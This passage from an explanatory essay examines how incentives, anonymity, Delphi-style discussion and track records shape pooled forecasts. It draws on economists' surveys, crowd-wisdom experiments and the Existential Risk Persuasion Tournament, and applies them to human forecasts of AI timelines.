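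In Laster and colleagues' model, employers reward forecasters partly for accuracy and partly for publicity. All the forecasters have the same information, and those who predict the exact outcome share the publicity. Suppose 100 economists agree that growth has a 25% chance of being 1%, a 50% chance of being 2% and a 25% chance of being 3%. If they all forecast 2%, each can expect an average of 0.5% of the publicity. If one economist switches to 3%, that economist has a 25% chance of getting all of it, so their expected share is 50 times as large.

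If publicity is all that matters, economists will keep switching until 25 of them say 1%, 50 say 2% and 25 say 3%. Each then expects one hundredth of the prize and has no reason to switch. The spread of forecasts matches the probabilities of the outcomes, even though the economists all agree on those probabilities. If employers also penalise errors, the forecasts cluster more closely around 2%.

Forecasters competing for a prize still have a reason to move away from the crowd when they have different information. Shifting a forecast slightly from their best guess, away from the crowd, barely reduces their chance of being right, because the probability curve is nearly flat at its peak, but it noticeably reduces the number of people who would share the prize. Marinovic and colleagues combine this contest with the desire for a good reputation, and find that forecasters report their true beliefs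 only when the two motives cancel out.

### What herding and exaggeration do to a pool

Suppose that 100 people forecast the same quantity. They all see a common signal, such as a published benchmark trend, and each also has a private signal, such as their own tests of an AI system. Each signal equals the truth plus an error that averages zero and has variance 1. The errors are independent, and nobody has any other information. A forecaster who puts weight *w* on the private signal and 1 − *w* on the common signal has an expected squared error of

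*w*² + (1 − *w*)²

Averaging *n* such forecasts divides the private part of the error by *n* but leaves the common part unchanged:

*w*²/*n* + (1 − *w*)²

The two signals are equally reliable, so an honest forecaster weights them equally. Suppose exaggerators instead give their private signals a weight of 0.8 and herders give theirs a weight of 0.2.

| Forecasters | Weight on private signal | Individual error | Error of the average of 100 | Variance among the forecasts |
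|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.253 | 0.25 |
| Exaggerators | 0.8 | 0.68 | 0.046 | 0.64 |
| Herders | 0.2 | 0.68 | 0.640 | 0.04 |

Exaggerating and herding make individual forecasts less accurate by the same amount, but they have opposite effects on the average. The average of exaggerated forecasts is much more accurate than the average of honest ones. Herding makes the average less accurate than honest forecasting does, and gives it nearly 14 times the expected squared error of the exaggerators' average.

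The average of honest forecasts is less accurate than it could be because each person sensibly gives half the weight to the common signal, and averaging leaves that weight unchanged. Someone who could see all 101 signals would weight them equally and have an expected squared error of 1/101, or about 0.01. The honest average gives the common signal about 50 times as much weight as that person would. Exaggeration partly corrects this, as extremizing can.

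Gemmi and Valchev (2023), in *Biased Surveys*, derive the same result in a more general model, and cite Lichtendahl and colleagues (2013) on how averaging removes the private errors. They describe a forecaster's motive with a single number, λ. The forecaster tries to minimise the squared error minus λ times the squared distance from the average forecast, so a positive λ rewards standing out and a negative λ rewards conformity. If everyone in the example has the same λ and expects the others to respond to it, a weight of 0.8 on the private signal corresponds to λ = 0.75.

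A weight of 0.2 on the private signal requires λ = −3, meaning that forecasters dislike distance from the crowd three times as much as error. Gemmi and Valchev consider only values of λ between −1 and 1. At λ = −1, the weight would be one third and the average would have an error of about 0.45, well above the 0.25 that honest forecasts would give.

Exaggeration helps the average mainly when private errors are independent. If any two people's private errors have a correlation of 0.5, the error is 0.38 for the honest average and 0.36 for the exaggerators' average. Herding still makes the average much worse, with an error of 0.66. AI forecasting is probably closer to this case, because forecasters' sources overlap so much. Even with independent errors, the average is slightly worse than the honest one if people exaggerate enough to put a weight of 1.5 on the private signal and −0.5 on the common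 one.

A reader also cannot infer herding from closely clustered forecasts. If the private signals had an error variance of 9 rather than 1, honest forecasters would put only a tenth of the weight on them, and the variance among their forecasts would be 0.09. They would look much like herders because they had little private information to report. For this reason, Marinovic and colleagues criticise empirical studies that treat a narrow spread as evidence of herding.

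### Economists in named surveys

Laster and colleagues tested their theory on 1,197 forecasts of the following year's US growth, which 129 firms and organisations made and *Blue Chip Economic Indicators* published between 1976 and 1995. They expected independent forecasters, such as small consultancies, to want publicity most, and industrial corporations, which mainly use forecasts for their own planning, to want it least.

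The independent forecasters' predictions differed from the consensus by 0.82 percentage points on average, compared with 0.37 for the industrial corporations. Banks were also relatively close to the consensus. The type of firm explained about 10% of the variation in how far forecasts were from the consensus, but less than 1% of the variation in whether they were above or below it. This pattern is more consistent with a desire to stand out than with a shared interest in optimistic or pessimistic forecasts.

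The independent forecasters, who deviated most from the consensus, also had the largest errors. The consensus beat all but one of the 38 firms with long enough records to compare, and its root mean squared error was 22% lower than the average firm's. However, comparing independent forecasters with other firms does not isolate the effect of publicity. A small consultancy may attract people with unusual economic theories or have fewer resources than a large corporation, and either could move its forecasts further from the consensus.

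In *Macroeconomics Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters*, Lamont (2002) studied *Business Week*'s survey of economists, which named the forecaster behind each prediction. He found that forecasters made more radical predictions as they became older and more established. These predictions were generally less accurate, so forecasters' accuracy worsened over their careers. Lamont concluded that concern for reputation influences published forecasts.

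Young economists may have more to lose from being wrong alone. But established economists may have grown more confident in their theories, or may run firms that need publicity. Laster and colleagues report that, in an earlier version of the study, Lamont found unconventional forecasts more common among economists whose firms bore their names. Experience, confidence and the value of attention can all increase with age, so the link between age and unconventional forecasts does not show which of them matters.

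Stark (1997), in *Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters in the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, tested that earlier version on another group of economists and got results that contradicted Lamont's. The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia runs the survey he used and publishes each person's forecasts under a code number rather than a name. Stark argued that a difference in the surveys' methods could explain both sets of results.

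The two surveys differ in who answers and when, as well as in whether forecasters are named, so comparing them cannot establish that established economists become bolder only when readers know who they are. *Business Week* collected annual forecasts for its year-end issue, while the Philadelphia survey collects forecasts every quarter. A fair test would require asking the same economists for the same forecasts at the same time, with and without their names.

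Evidence on stock-market analysts is mixed too. In the studies that Marinovic and colleagues review, less experienced analysts tend to herd more, as Lamont's result would suggest. Yet direct tests of analysts' earnings forecasts show exaggeration overall, while one study of their buy and sell recommendations suggests herding.

Marinovic and colleagues estimated the balance of the two motives in the *Business Week* survey directly, using 1,318 growth forecasts for 1972 to 2004. They found that economists put a weight of about 0.27 on their private information, while honest forecasters with equally good information would have put 0.13. On this model, the economists were therefore exaggerating, and the researchers could not rule out that competition was their only motive. The calculation treats each forecast as an independent observation, although economists in the same year face the same surprises.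 It also assumes that everyone starts from the same expectations. Long-standing differences of opinion between economists would make their forecasts vary more, and this variation could appear in the estimate as exaggeration.

### Why anonymity may not remove the incentive

The Philadelphia survey hides forecasters' names partly to encourage honest answers. Marinovic and colleagues quote the economist Dean Croushore, who argued in 1993 that anonymity lets participants report extreme views without feeling pressure to conform. He also acknowledged the drawback that participants get no credit for good forecasts and no blame for bad ones.

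Gemmi and Valchev found signs of exaggeration in the Philadelphia survey, although by that argument anonymous forecasts should show little sign of strategic behaviour. They tested whether each economist's errors could be predicted from two things the economist already knew when answering: how much the economist had just changed their own forecast, and the gap between the average forecast the survey had published the previous quarter and the economist's own previous forecast. If economists used information efficiently and reported honestly, neither would predict their errors.

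For growth in gross domestic product (GDP), forecast three quarters ahead, the coefficient on the gap was 0.57. If the previous average had been one percentage point above an economist's own forecast, then for a given revision, growth tended to exceed the economist's new forecast by 0.57 points more than if there had been no gap. This means the economist had moved too little towards the average. The coefficient was positive for all 15 variables that Gemmi and Valchev studied, ranging from 0.44 to 0.93. For 12 of them, economists also overreacted significantly to the rest of their new information. Exaggerators in the signal example produce the same pattern, putting too much weight on private information and too little on public information.

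For most variables, economists also gave too little weight to the latest official figures, though they underweighted the previous average forecast more. Gemmi and Valchev take this difference as a sign that economists wanted to distance themselves from the consensus in particular.

One proposed explanation for exaggeration in an anonymous survey is that respondents do not prepare special forecasts for it. The evidence comes from a different survey, run by the European Central Bank. When the bank asked participants how they answered its anonymous questionnaire, more than 90% in 2008 and more than 80% in 2013 said they submitted their latest available forecast rather than making a new one. If an economist has already shaped that forecast for clients or journalists, their anonymous survey response will contain the same distortion.

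Marinovic and colleagues suggest two reasons for such reuse. Economists have no reason to put effort into changing a forecast, and those who did change one might worry that the survey's editor, who knows their identities even though readers don't, would notice that the two versions differed. They also found that forecasts in the Philadelphia survey were more dispersed than those in the *Business Week* survey, the opposite of what one would expect if anonymity had removed exaggeration.

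Gemmi and Valchev then looked for forecasters with less reason to compete for attention. Economists at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, prepare a forecast for policymakers before each interest-rate meeting, and the bank publishes it only after five years. The table compares the coefficients on the gap with the previous quarter's published average. A coefficient of zero means forecasters gave public information the right relative weight. Standard errors are in brackets.

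| Variable, three quarters ahead | Philadelphia survey | Federal Reserve staff |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal GDP | 0.75 (0.07) | −0.03 (0.24) |
| Real GDP | 0.57 (0.08) | 0.22 (0.18) |
| Industrial production | 0.79 (0.08) | 0.01 (0.14) |
| Unemployment | 0.44 (0.11) | −0.10 (0.09) |
| Federal government consumption | 0.91 (0.03) | 0.46 (0.21) |
| Consumer prices | 0.68 (0.08) | 1.11 (0.39) |

Gemmi and Valchev conclude that the staff largely avoid the private forecasters' errors. They acknowledge government consumption as an exception but do not discuss consumer prices, where the staff coefficient differs significantly from zero. The staff coefficients are also much less precise, because there is only one staff forecast each quarter, so a coefficient near zero is weaker evidence than it looks. But the groups do seem to differ, because the staff coefficient is lower by more than twice the combined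 standard error for eight of the 11 variables available for both.

Publicity is only one possible reason for the difference. The staff agree on a single forecast, and discussing it may remove some of the errors and enthusiasms that remain in an individual's forecast. They also have more resources than many private firms. The comparison would be more convincing if the same people had made one forecast to publish and another to keep confidential.

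### How much disagreement could be strategic

Exaggeration makes forecasters appear to disagree more than they do. Gemmi and Valchev fitted their model to the survey to estimate what economists really believed. For real GDP growth, they estimated a dispersion of 0.41 in economists' true beliefs, compared with 0.92 in the reported forecasts. They describe the dispersion of beliefs as 20–80% lower than that of forecasts, depending on the variable, but their detailed results range from 18% for business investment to about 98% for government consumption.

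They also estimate that exaggeration has made the average forecast more accurate. For real GDP growth, the average of the reported forecasts had a mean squared error of 0.78, while the average of economists' true beliefs would have had an error of 1.14. If this is right, persuading economists to be honest would improve their individual forecasts but make the published average worse. In the fitted model, λ averages about 0.7, close to the 0.75 that produces the exaggerators in the signal example.

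These estimates rely on the theory they illustrate. Gemmi and Valchev did not observe the economists' true beliefs, but inferred them by assuming that economists form beliefs rationally and then distort their forecasts to stand out. The fitted model also reproduces only part of the main finding, because the coefficient it predicts on the gap with the published average is too low for every variable. For real GDP, it predicts 0.13, compared with 0.57 in the data. Gemmi and Valchev therefore consider the model conservative, but the shortfall could equally mean that something besides a desire to stand out leads economists to neglect public information.

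### Strategy or overconfidence

Economists could also report their beliefs honestly but form them badly. Bordalo and colleagues (2020) found that economists in the Philadelphia survey tend to revise their forecasts too far when new information arrives, and attributed this to a bias in how people form expectations. Someone who trusts their own analysis too much will produce forecasts much like an exaggerator's without trying to impress anyone.

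In *Forecaster Misbehavior*, Broer and Kohlhas compared the two explanations using forecasts of US growth and inflation from the same survey. They found that individual forecasters overreact to both public and private information. They argue that either a desire to stand out or overconfidence can explain overreaction in general, but only overconfidence can explain a substantial overreaction to public information.

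This conflicts with Gemmi and Valchev's finding that economists react too little to public information. The disagreement is about how to measure what was new to each forecaster. A published average of 3% surprises someone who expected 1% but not someone who expected 3%. Broer and Kohlhas related forecast errors to the average itself, whereas Gemmi and Valchev subtracted each economist's own previous forecast from it. When Gemmi and Valchev used the average alone, they also got both positive and negative coefficients. Subtracting the previous forecast made the coefficients positive for every variable.

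Gemmi and Valchev's method suits forecasters who update every quarter, because the effect of new information depends on what each person expected before. But overconfidence could also explain underreaction to public information because, as Gemmi and Valchev acknowledge, people who overestimate the quality of their private information will give too little weight to everything else. Their main evidence for a strategic motive is therefore the contrast with Federal Reserve staff and the especially weak response to the consensus. Neither is conclusive, since overconfident people might also dismiss their competitors' opinions more readily than official statistics.

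Data errors could also explain part of the overreaction that Bordalo and colleagues found. If someone mistakenly types a forecast that is too high, both the revision and the later error will be too large, so the forecaster will appear to have overreacted. When Gemmi and Valchev removed outliers more strictly, the evidence for general overreaction became much weaker, while the evidence for neglect of public information hardly changed.

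The cause matters for survey design. If economists exaggerate to attract attention, a confidential forecast prepared specially for the survey should be more honest. If they are overconfident, hiding their names will change little, and feedback on their past errors is more likely to help.

### Pressures on AI forecasters

Some influences on AI forecasts are documented, but they do not amount to herding or exaggeration. Kokotajlo, for instance, partly deferred to Lifland, but he did so openly, and it may well have improved his forecast. Readers who mistook the title of *AI 2027* for its authors' median thought the forecast was more dramatic than it was, though no one had misreported a belief.

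People who agree to forecast a subject may also differ from those who don't. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 experts about digital minds, meaning computer systems capable of subjective experience. The median estimates were a 20% chance that such systems would exist by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2050. Caviola and Saad caution that their sample probably contained too many people who consider digital minds likely or important. Such a sample can produce an early pooled date even if everyone in it answers honestly, and anonymity would not correct this.

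The economists' models suggest pressures that AI forecasters could face, but they cannot show that anyone gives in to them. Both main theories assume that an audience eventually learns the outcome. But a forecaster who predicts AGI in 2050 may have retired by then, and people judging the forecast today can compare it only with other opinions.

Marinovic and colleagues consider the extreme case in which the audience never learns the outcome. Forecasters who cared only about their reputation would always repeat the public expectation, because departing from it could reveal that their private information was poor. For AI, this suggests that forecasters would move towards the dates their own colleagues consider reasonable. Someone at a company that expects AGI within three years would feel pressure to give an early date, and someone in a sceptical university department a late one. Such pressure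 could have contributed to the differences that Gruetzemacher and colleagues found between AI conferences, but people with different honest views may also have chosen to attend different conferences.

A contest for accuracy motivates forecasters less when nobody can win for decades. It should matter more for forecasts of next year's benchmark scores, which organisers can check and rank. Laster and colleagues mention another possible motive, the "Rolodex hypothesis", in which journalists who want a range of views may keep calling the same well-known optimist or pessimist, whether or not that person has ever been right. A commentator who always expects AGI within two years, or who insists that it will never arrive, could benefit in the same way. Laster and colleagues observe that such forecasters should be consistently above or below the consensus. For AI timelines, that test would not distinguish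 them from people who sincerely hold an unusual view.

Anonymity might change AI researchers' answers more than economists'. Economists who answer surveys can usually reuse a recent forecast they made for their employers. Most of the researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed have probably never published a timeline they could reuse. Well-known AI forecasters, however, already have dates on record, so they would have to contradict themselves in front of the organiser to give a different answer privately.

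An organiser could test these conjectures by randomly telling some participants that their forecasts will appear with their names and others that their names will be left out. A difference between the two groups would show that attribution affects forecasts, even before the outcomes are known. Gemmi and Valchev's method requires known outcomes, but it would suit a panel that repeatedly forecasts benchmark results and publishes its average between rounds, where it could show whether panelists give that average too much or too little weight. For a question such as when AGI will arrive, there are no forecast errors to analyse yet, so only the randomised comparison is possible now.

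## Anonymous discussion within a group

Forecasters who discuss a question can learn from each other's evidence, but they usually also learn who holds which view. A forecaster may then shift towards a colleague's forecast because the colleague is senior, or refuse to shift because others are watching. To avoid this, an organiser can hide the forecasters' names from each other while they exchange evidence, whether or not the published report names them.

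### How the Delphi method works

The best-known form of anonymous group discussion is the Delphi method, in which people make repeated unattributed estimates and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. Norman Dalkey, Olaf Helmer and others developed it at RAND during the Cold War. *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963) describes an early trial for the US Air Force. Seven experts put themselves in the position of a Soviet planner and estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American munitions production by a given amount. The highest answer was at first about 100 times the lowest and, after five questionnaires, only about twice the lowest, though nobody could check whether the estimates were right.

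Suppose an organiser uses the method to ask twelve people when AI will be able to do all of a software engineer's work. Each person first answers alone. If they started with a meeting instead, the head of a laboratory might open by saying 2028, and a junior researcher who had intended to say 2040 might keep quiet. A private first answer records the junior researcher's view before the head's can affect it.

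The organiser then tells everyone how the answers are distributed, but not who gave them. *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes a version with four questionnaires, in which the organiser invites anyone whose answer falls outside the middle half of the group's answers to defend it or reconsider. The organiser can pass on these reasons without names, so that the others judge the argument for 2040 without knowing its author's rank. In *Delphi*, Dalkey was also concerned that talkative people can sway a meeting whether or not they know much about the subject.

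Everyone then answers again in private. Dalkey and Helmer thought that face-to-face argument encourages people to defend positions they have already taken. In a Delphi round, a laboratory head can change a forecast from 2028 to 2034 without any colleague noticing.

The organiser pools the answers from the last round, usually by taking the median. The group doesn't have to agree on a figure, so someone who still thinks the answer is 2040 can say so without holding up the others.

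These steps reduce the pressure to conform but do not remove it. If only panelists with unusual answers have to explain them, the easiest way to avoid explaining is to move towards the median. Anonymity may also fail in a field as small as AI forecasting, where panelists could recognise a well-known colleague from a favourite argument.

### Delphi groups, ordinary groups and simple averages

*The Delphi Method* (Dalkey, 1969) reports experiments that RAND ran in 1968 to compare anonymous feedback with face-to-face discussion. Fourteen groups, mainly of university students, gave about 13,000 answers to factual questions. The students were unlikely to know the answers, but the researchers could look them up. Anonymous feedback improved a group's estimate more often than it worsened it, while face-to-face discussion did the opposite.

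Later experiments mostly favour Delphi too. Rowe and Wright (1999), in *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool*, reviewed studies comparing Delphi with ordinary discussion and with "statistical groups", whose members never interact and whose answers the researcher averages.

| Compared with | Delphi more accurate | Delphi less accurate | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical groups | 12 studies | 2 studies | 2 studies |
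| Ordinary discussion groups | 5 studies | 1 study | 2 studies |

This count weights small and large studies equally and does not measure how much accuracy improved. Rowe and Wright also found no consistent evidence that Delphi beats other structured group methods, so the benefit may come from having some sensible procedure rather than from anonymity. Besides being anonymous, members of a Delphi group write instead of speaking, answer more than once and never have to agree, so comparing Delphi groups with meetings cannot isolate the effect of hiding names.

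Many of these experiments also simplified the method, often by recruiting students instead of experts and giving them only a summary of the numbers. Leaving out the reasons probably matters, because reasons seem to have a different effect from numbers. Rowe and Wright (1996) had some participants forecast again with no feedback, some with a statistical summary and some with other people's reasons. Those who saw reasons changed their forecasts least, but they were the only group whose changes tended to improve accuracy.

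In a later guide to running Delphi studies, Rowe and Wright (2001) therefore recommend sharing panelists' reasons along with the average or median answer. They also suggest using five to 20 experts with varied knowledge and continuing until the answers are stable, which usually takes about three rounds. A panel on AI could follow all of this advice, but getting independent first answers would be harder because many AI researchers have already seen the published forecasts of the AI Futures Project or Metaculus.

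### When seeing other people's answers makes a group worse

Other people's forecasts can influence a forecaster even when they are anonymous. *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011) tested this with 144 students in Switzerland. The students answered questions about geography and crime in groups of 12, giving five successive estimates for each question. Between estimates they saw the group's average answer, everyone's individual answers, or nothing. They earned money for accurate answers and did not know whose estimates they were seeing.

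When students could see other people's estimates, their answers became more similar, but the group's estimate did not become more accurate. The correct answer also tended to be nearer the edge of the group's range, or outside it. Students still became more confident as their answers converged.

Suppose, for example, that three people expect an AI milestone in 2030, 2036 and 2045, and it happens in 2031. Their mean forecast is 2037. If each person moves halfway towards that mean, their forecasts become 2033.5, 2036.5 and 2041. The mean is still 2037, so the pooled forecast is no better, but the range no longer includes 2031. An official who took the narrower range as a sign of greater certainty would be worse off than with the original forecasts.

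The individual forecasts still improve on average. Their average squared error falls from 74 to 45.5, because the person who said 2045 moves much closer to the truth, while the other two move only slightly further from it. Whether the discussion helped therefore depends on whether someone uses the group's average or one member's forecast.

The average can also improve if the people closest to the truth move least. If one person moves only a tenth of the way to the mean and the other two move halfway, the new mean is about 2036.1 when that person said 2030, and about 2038.1 when that person said 2045.

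In *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds* (Becker, Brackbill and Centola, 2017), the more accurate people were indeed more stubborn. The researchers recruited 1,360 people online and put them in groups of 40 to estimate quantities such as the calories in a meal. They randomly assigned participants to three conditions. In decentralised networks, everyone saw the average answer of the same number of other people. In centralised networks, one person's answer reached everybody else. Control groups answered repeatedly without seeing others' answers.

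The decentralised groups' average estimates became more accurate because participants who were further from the truth revised their answers more. In the centralised groups, the average moved towards the central person's estimate, which helped only if that estimate lay in the direction of the truth. In the three-person example, if the other two saw only the forecast of 2045 and moved halfway towards it, the mean would shift from 2037 to 2041. If they saw only the forecast of 2030, it would shift to 2033.5.

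These participants did not know each other either, so a group can rely too heavily on one person even when nobody defers to rank. An AI timeline that everyone reads could have the same effect as the person in the middle of a centralised network, even if its author used a pseudonym. A Delphi summary gives members' numbers more equal influence, though one persuasive explanation might still sway the whole panel.

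Researchers disagree about how much the network matters. Centola (2022), in *Network Science of Collective Intelligence*, describes centralisation as the key network property governing the accuracy of a crowd's average. But the collective estimates of Lorenz and colleagues' groups did not improve, even though every member had equal influence. Almaatouq and colleagues (2020), in *When social influence promotes the wisdom of crowds*, re-analysed four experimental datasets covering 4,002 people and concluded that the network's effect depends on how the initial answers are distributed.

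Suppose five people forecast 2032, 2034, 2036, 2038 and 2130, and the event happens in 2035. Before any discussion, the median is 2036, but the 2130 forecast pulls the mean to 2054, so four of the five people are much closer to the truth than the mean is. If discussion drew everyone towards one person chosen at random, the mean would usually improve. If the first forecasts were instead spread evenly around the truth, the mean would already be right and the same influence would make it worse. Timelines often include a few very distant dates, so a group that reports its mean may have more to gain from discussion than one that reports its median.

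*Network Structures of Collective Intelligence* (2020) applies the same reasoning to ordinary conversation, where some people become more influential than others without anyone planning it. It concludes that open discussion can be more or less accurate than a managed process such as Delphi, depending on who gains influence and what the members believed beforehand. An organiser with only the first-round forecasts of AGI cannot tell which case applies, because that depends on the true answer.

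### Anonymity and careless answers

The strongest early criticism of Delphi came from within RAND, in Sackman's *Delphi Assessment* (1974), which concluded that the method was unreliable and unvalidated and recommended replacing it with more rigorous questionnaires. One of his objections was that anonymous panelists may answer hastily or repeat fashionable opinions because nobody can hold them responsible for their answers. In his book *Delphi Critique*, he also argued that the agreement Delphi produces comes from group suggestion and is not a real consensus.

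Rowe and Wright reply that much of the criticism, including Sackman's, was about badly run early studies. Poorly written questions and carelessly chosen experts would spoil a survey whether or not it was anonymous. The organiser can know who gave each answer even if the other panelists do not, and can remove someone who never gives reasons. Taking the median limits the harm from a few careless answers.

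These replies answer the objection about responsibility better than the one about suggestion. Lorenz and colleagues' results support Sackman's view that people can converge without learning anything. *Experiments in Group Prediction* (Dalkey, 1968) likewise reported that the spread of answers usually narrows with each round, which would happen whether the members were weighing evidence or copying the median. The studies in which Delphi beat a simple average suggest that people often do learn something, but those studies used questions with known answers, so they don't assure readers that an AI panel converging on 2035 has learned anything.

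Someone who has to defend a forecast in front of colleagues may prepare it more carefully but also become less willing to abandon it. Central bankers face the same problem when they know their words will be published.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, was the largest attempt to get forecasters with opposing views on AI to persuade each other. It included 172 questions about AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics, climate change and other risks. The organisers wanted to find out whether people who disagreed could change each other's forecasts, and whether skill at short-term forecasting was related to views about the long term (*What did forecasters get right and wrong*, Forecasting Research Institute).

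The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Two posts by Rose Hadshar, including one with the institute on the tournament's AI timelines, swap these numbers, but the experts listed by field in the institute's main report add up to 80: 32 in AI, 15 in long-term risks generally, 12 in biological risks, 12 in nuclear risks and nine in climate.

The tournament had four stages. Participants first forecast alone, as in a Delphi study. They then discussed the questions in teams of only experts or only superforecasters. In the third stage the organisers combined the two kinds of team, and in the fourth participants could also read another team's arguments. Participants could revise their forecasts throughout, and each team wrote a joint summary of its members' main arguments.

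Hiding names mattered less in the XPT than in a Delphi study, where panelists see numbers and reasons without attribution. XPT teammates exchanged written comments for weeks, so even someone who knew a teammate only by a username could connect that person's arguments and form an opinion of their judgement. Participants in the early teams also knew which side their teammates were on, and one later wondered whether strong team identities had made both sides more stubborn.

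The organisers paid for persuasion as well as accuracy. According to the recruitment notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, teams would write explanations that changed other people's minds "in the right direction". An explanation earned credit if it made others' forecasts more accurate, so participants would not be rewarded for misleading their teammates.

This works only for questions that resolve soon. For distant ones, the organisers drew on reciprocal scoring, which Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had proposed in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*. The method rewards skilled forecasters for predicting each other's judgements. These predictions can be scored straight away, but the scores reflect how well forecasters know what others think, which may differ from what will happen.

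*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's views during four months of discussion, and that the experts remained more pessimistic, especially about the long-term dangers of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the results adds that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants.

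The final AI timelines in Hadshar's post were also far apart. One set of questions was about the probability that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by a given year that AGI exists. Another was about the year in which a single system would meet four standards of ability, including passing a two-hour Turing test, in which judges try to tell the system from a human.

| Median final forecast | Superforecasters | Experts |
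|---|---|---|
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | 1% | 3% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2050 | 20.5% | 45.5% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2100 | 74.8% | 85% |
| Year of the advanced system | 2060 | 2046 |

At most 15 experts answered the questions about Bostrom, and only five of them specialised in AI. The 14-year gap in the last row is based on answers from 23 or 24 experts and slightly more superforecasters. A few different answers could therefore change the exact figures, but the experts' median forecast is more optimistic about AI progress than the superforecasters' in every row.

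Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that participants looked for evidence that supported what they already believed, and did so more freely when no outcome could soon embarrass them. The researchers found that the people most worried about AI gave unusually extreme forecasts for the long term but not for the short term. These people also overestimated how worried the other participants were.

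Participants proposed more mundane explanations in the comments on the institute's announcement. One said that people had already spent months on the tournament by the time the two groups met, and that the discussion was then optional. Another doubted that written comments posted at different times could resolve such complicated disagreements. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so the discussion lost many of the people with specialist knowledge.

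People can reason well and still fail to converge, because someone who hears a strong argument for a view they have already considered may have little reason to move. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, so neither had an obvious claim to be right. But at least one group's typical long-term forecast must be badly wrong, and four months of argument did not reveal which group's it was.

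The institute also surveyed participants after the tournament, without rewards or teams. One question in both asked whether the world economy will, in some year before 2100, grow to more than 15% above its previous peak. Among superforecasters who answered the survey, the median probability was 2.75% during the tournament and 3% afterwards, which gives no sign that teammates or rewards had held their answers down. The experts' median fell from 16.9% to 10%, but only ten experts answered the question in the tournament and 58 in the survey, so the fall may reflect a change in who responded.

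## Track records and partial anonymity

When discussion doesn't settle whose judgement is better, as in the XPT, an organiser can check how each person's earlier forecasts turned out. The organiser can do this even if the forecasters use pseudonyms.

### What a lasting identity allows

The Philadelphia survey of economists is partly anonymous. Each report lists recent participants by name, but the public database does not link any forecast to a name (Croushore and Stark, 2019, *Fifty Years of the Survey of Professional Forecasters*). The European Central Bank does the same in its survey (Clements, Rich and Tracy, 2022, *Surveys of Professionals*). Each economist keeps the same ID number from one survey to the next, so researchers can find out which economists are more accurate, usually disagree with the others or are unusually uncertain.

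Code numbers also let an organiser see who has stopped answering. Suppose five panelists expect AGI in 2030, 2032, 2035, 2045 and 2060, so the median is 2035. If the last two leave, the median falls to 2032, although nobody has changed their mind. An organiser who can match answers between rounds can avoid this by reporting the change only for people who answered both times. Economists' surveys have the same problem. Clements and colleagues note that participants join, leave and skip questions.

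An organiser who can contact a forecaster can also ask what an answer meant. In *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Reynolds interviewed Dan Mayland about two of LEAP's questions. One was whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics. Mayland gave only 2% by 2027, mainly because the institute that awards the prizes waits at least two years after a solution is published. He gave 40% by 2030, about twice the panel's median, but someone who saw only the 2% might have thought he doubted AI's mathematical ability.

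On the other question, Mayland expected driverless cars to make up 2.2% of US ride-hailing trips in 2027, while the median expert expected 7.3%. He thought regulation and other practical obstacles would hold back the cars even as AI improved. An organiser could also collect explanations like these from an anonymous panelist, but readers could not ask the panelist follow-up questions directly.

A code number is less useful to readers who want to know whether a forecaster works for an AI company, or whether the forecast matches what the person has said elsewhere. The number may also refer to more than one person. Clements and colleagues report that when an economist in the Philadelphia survey changes jobs, the number sometimes moves with the economist and sometimes stays with the firm, depending on which seems more closely associated with the forecast.

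Code numbers do not guarantee anonymity. If an economist publishes an unusual forecast and gives the same figure to the survey, a reader could work out which code number is theirs and look up their whole record. On a public website where people choose their own usernames, someone could open ten accounts, make different forecasts with each and later draw attention to the best one. The organiser of a closed panel can prevent this by giving each participant a single code number.

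### Whether skill lasts

A track record is useful only if accurate forecasters tend to stay accurate. *The Wisdom of Small Crowds* (Mannes, Soll and Larrick, 2012), an early draft of a later paper, describes one who did not. The economist Sung Won Sohn was the most accurate member of a *Wall Street Journal* panel of roughly 50 forecasters in the second half of 2005. For the next six months, his forecasts of growth and inflation ranked 34th and 32nd.

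Better evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, a research team that competed in a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency from 2011 to 2015. Its participants answered questions about world events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a given date. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) analyzes more than 150,000 of these forecasts, made over two years by 743 people about 199 events, and reports lasting differences in accuracy between individuals.

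In *Crowd prediction systems*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2024) found a correlation of 0.38 between people's rankings in one season and the next, among those who gave probabilities directly. If the relationship is linear, someone at the 90th percentile in one season should on average be near the 65th in the next (50 + 0.38 × 40 ≈ 65). One good season is therefore evidence of skill, but it probably overstates how skilled the person is.

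That correlation leaves out the project's most successful participants. Each season the project named the top 2% as superforecasters and put them in teams together. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that they stayed highly accurate for two years instead of falling back towards the average. Working with other able people may have helped them, so their results may reflect more than individual skill.

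Atanasov and colleagues cite earlier research in which the psychologist Philip Tetlock, one of the Good Judgment Project's leaders, found that education, professional experience and eminence had surprisingly little to do with forecasting accuracy. A reader may therefore learn more from an unnamed forecaster with a long scored record than from a famous one without a record.

### Choosing and weighting forecasters

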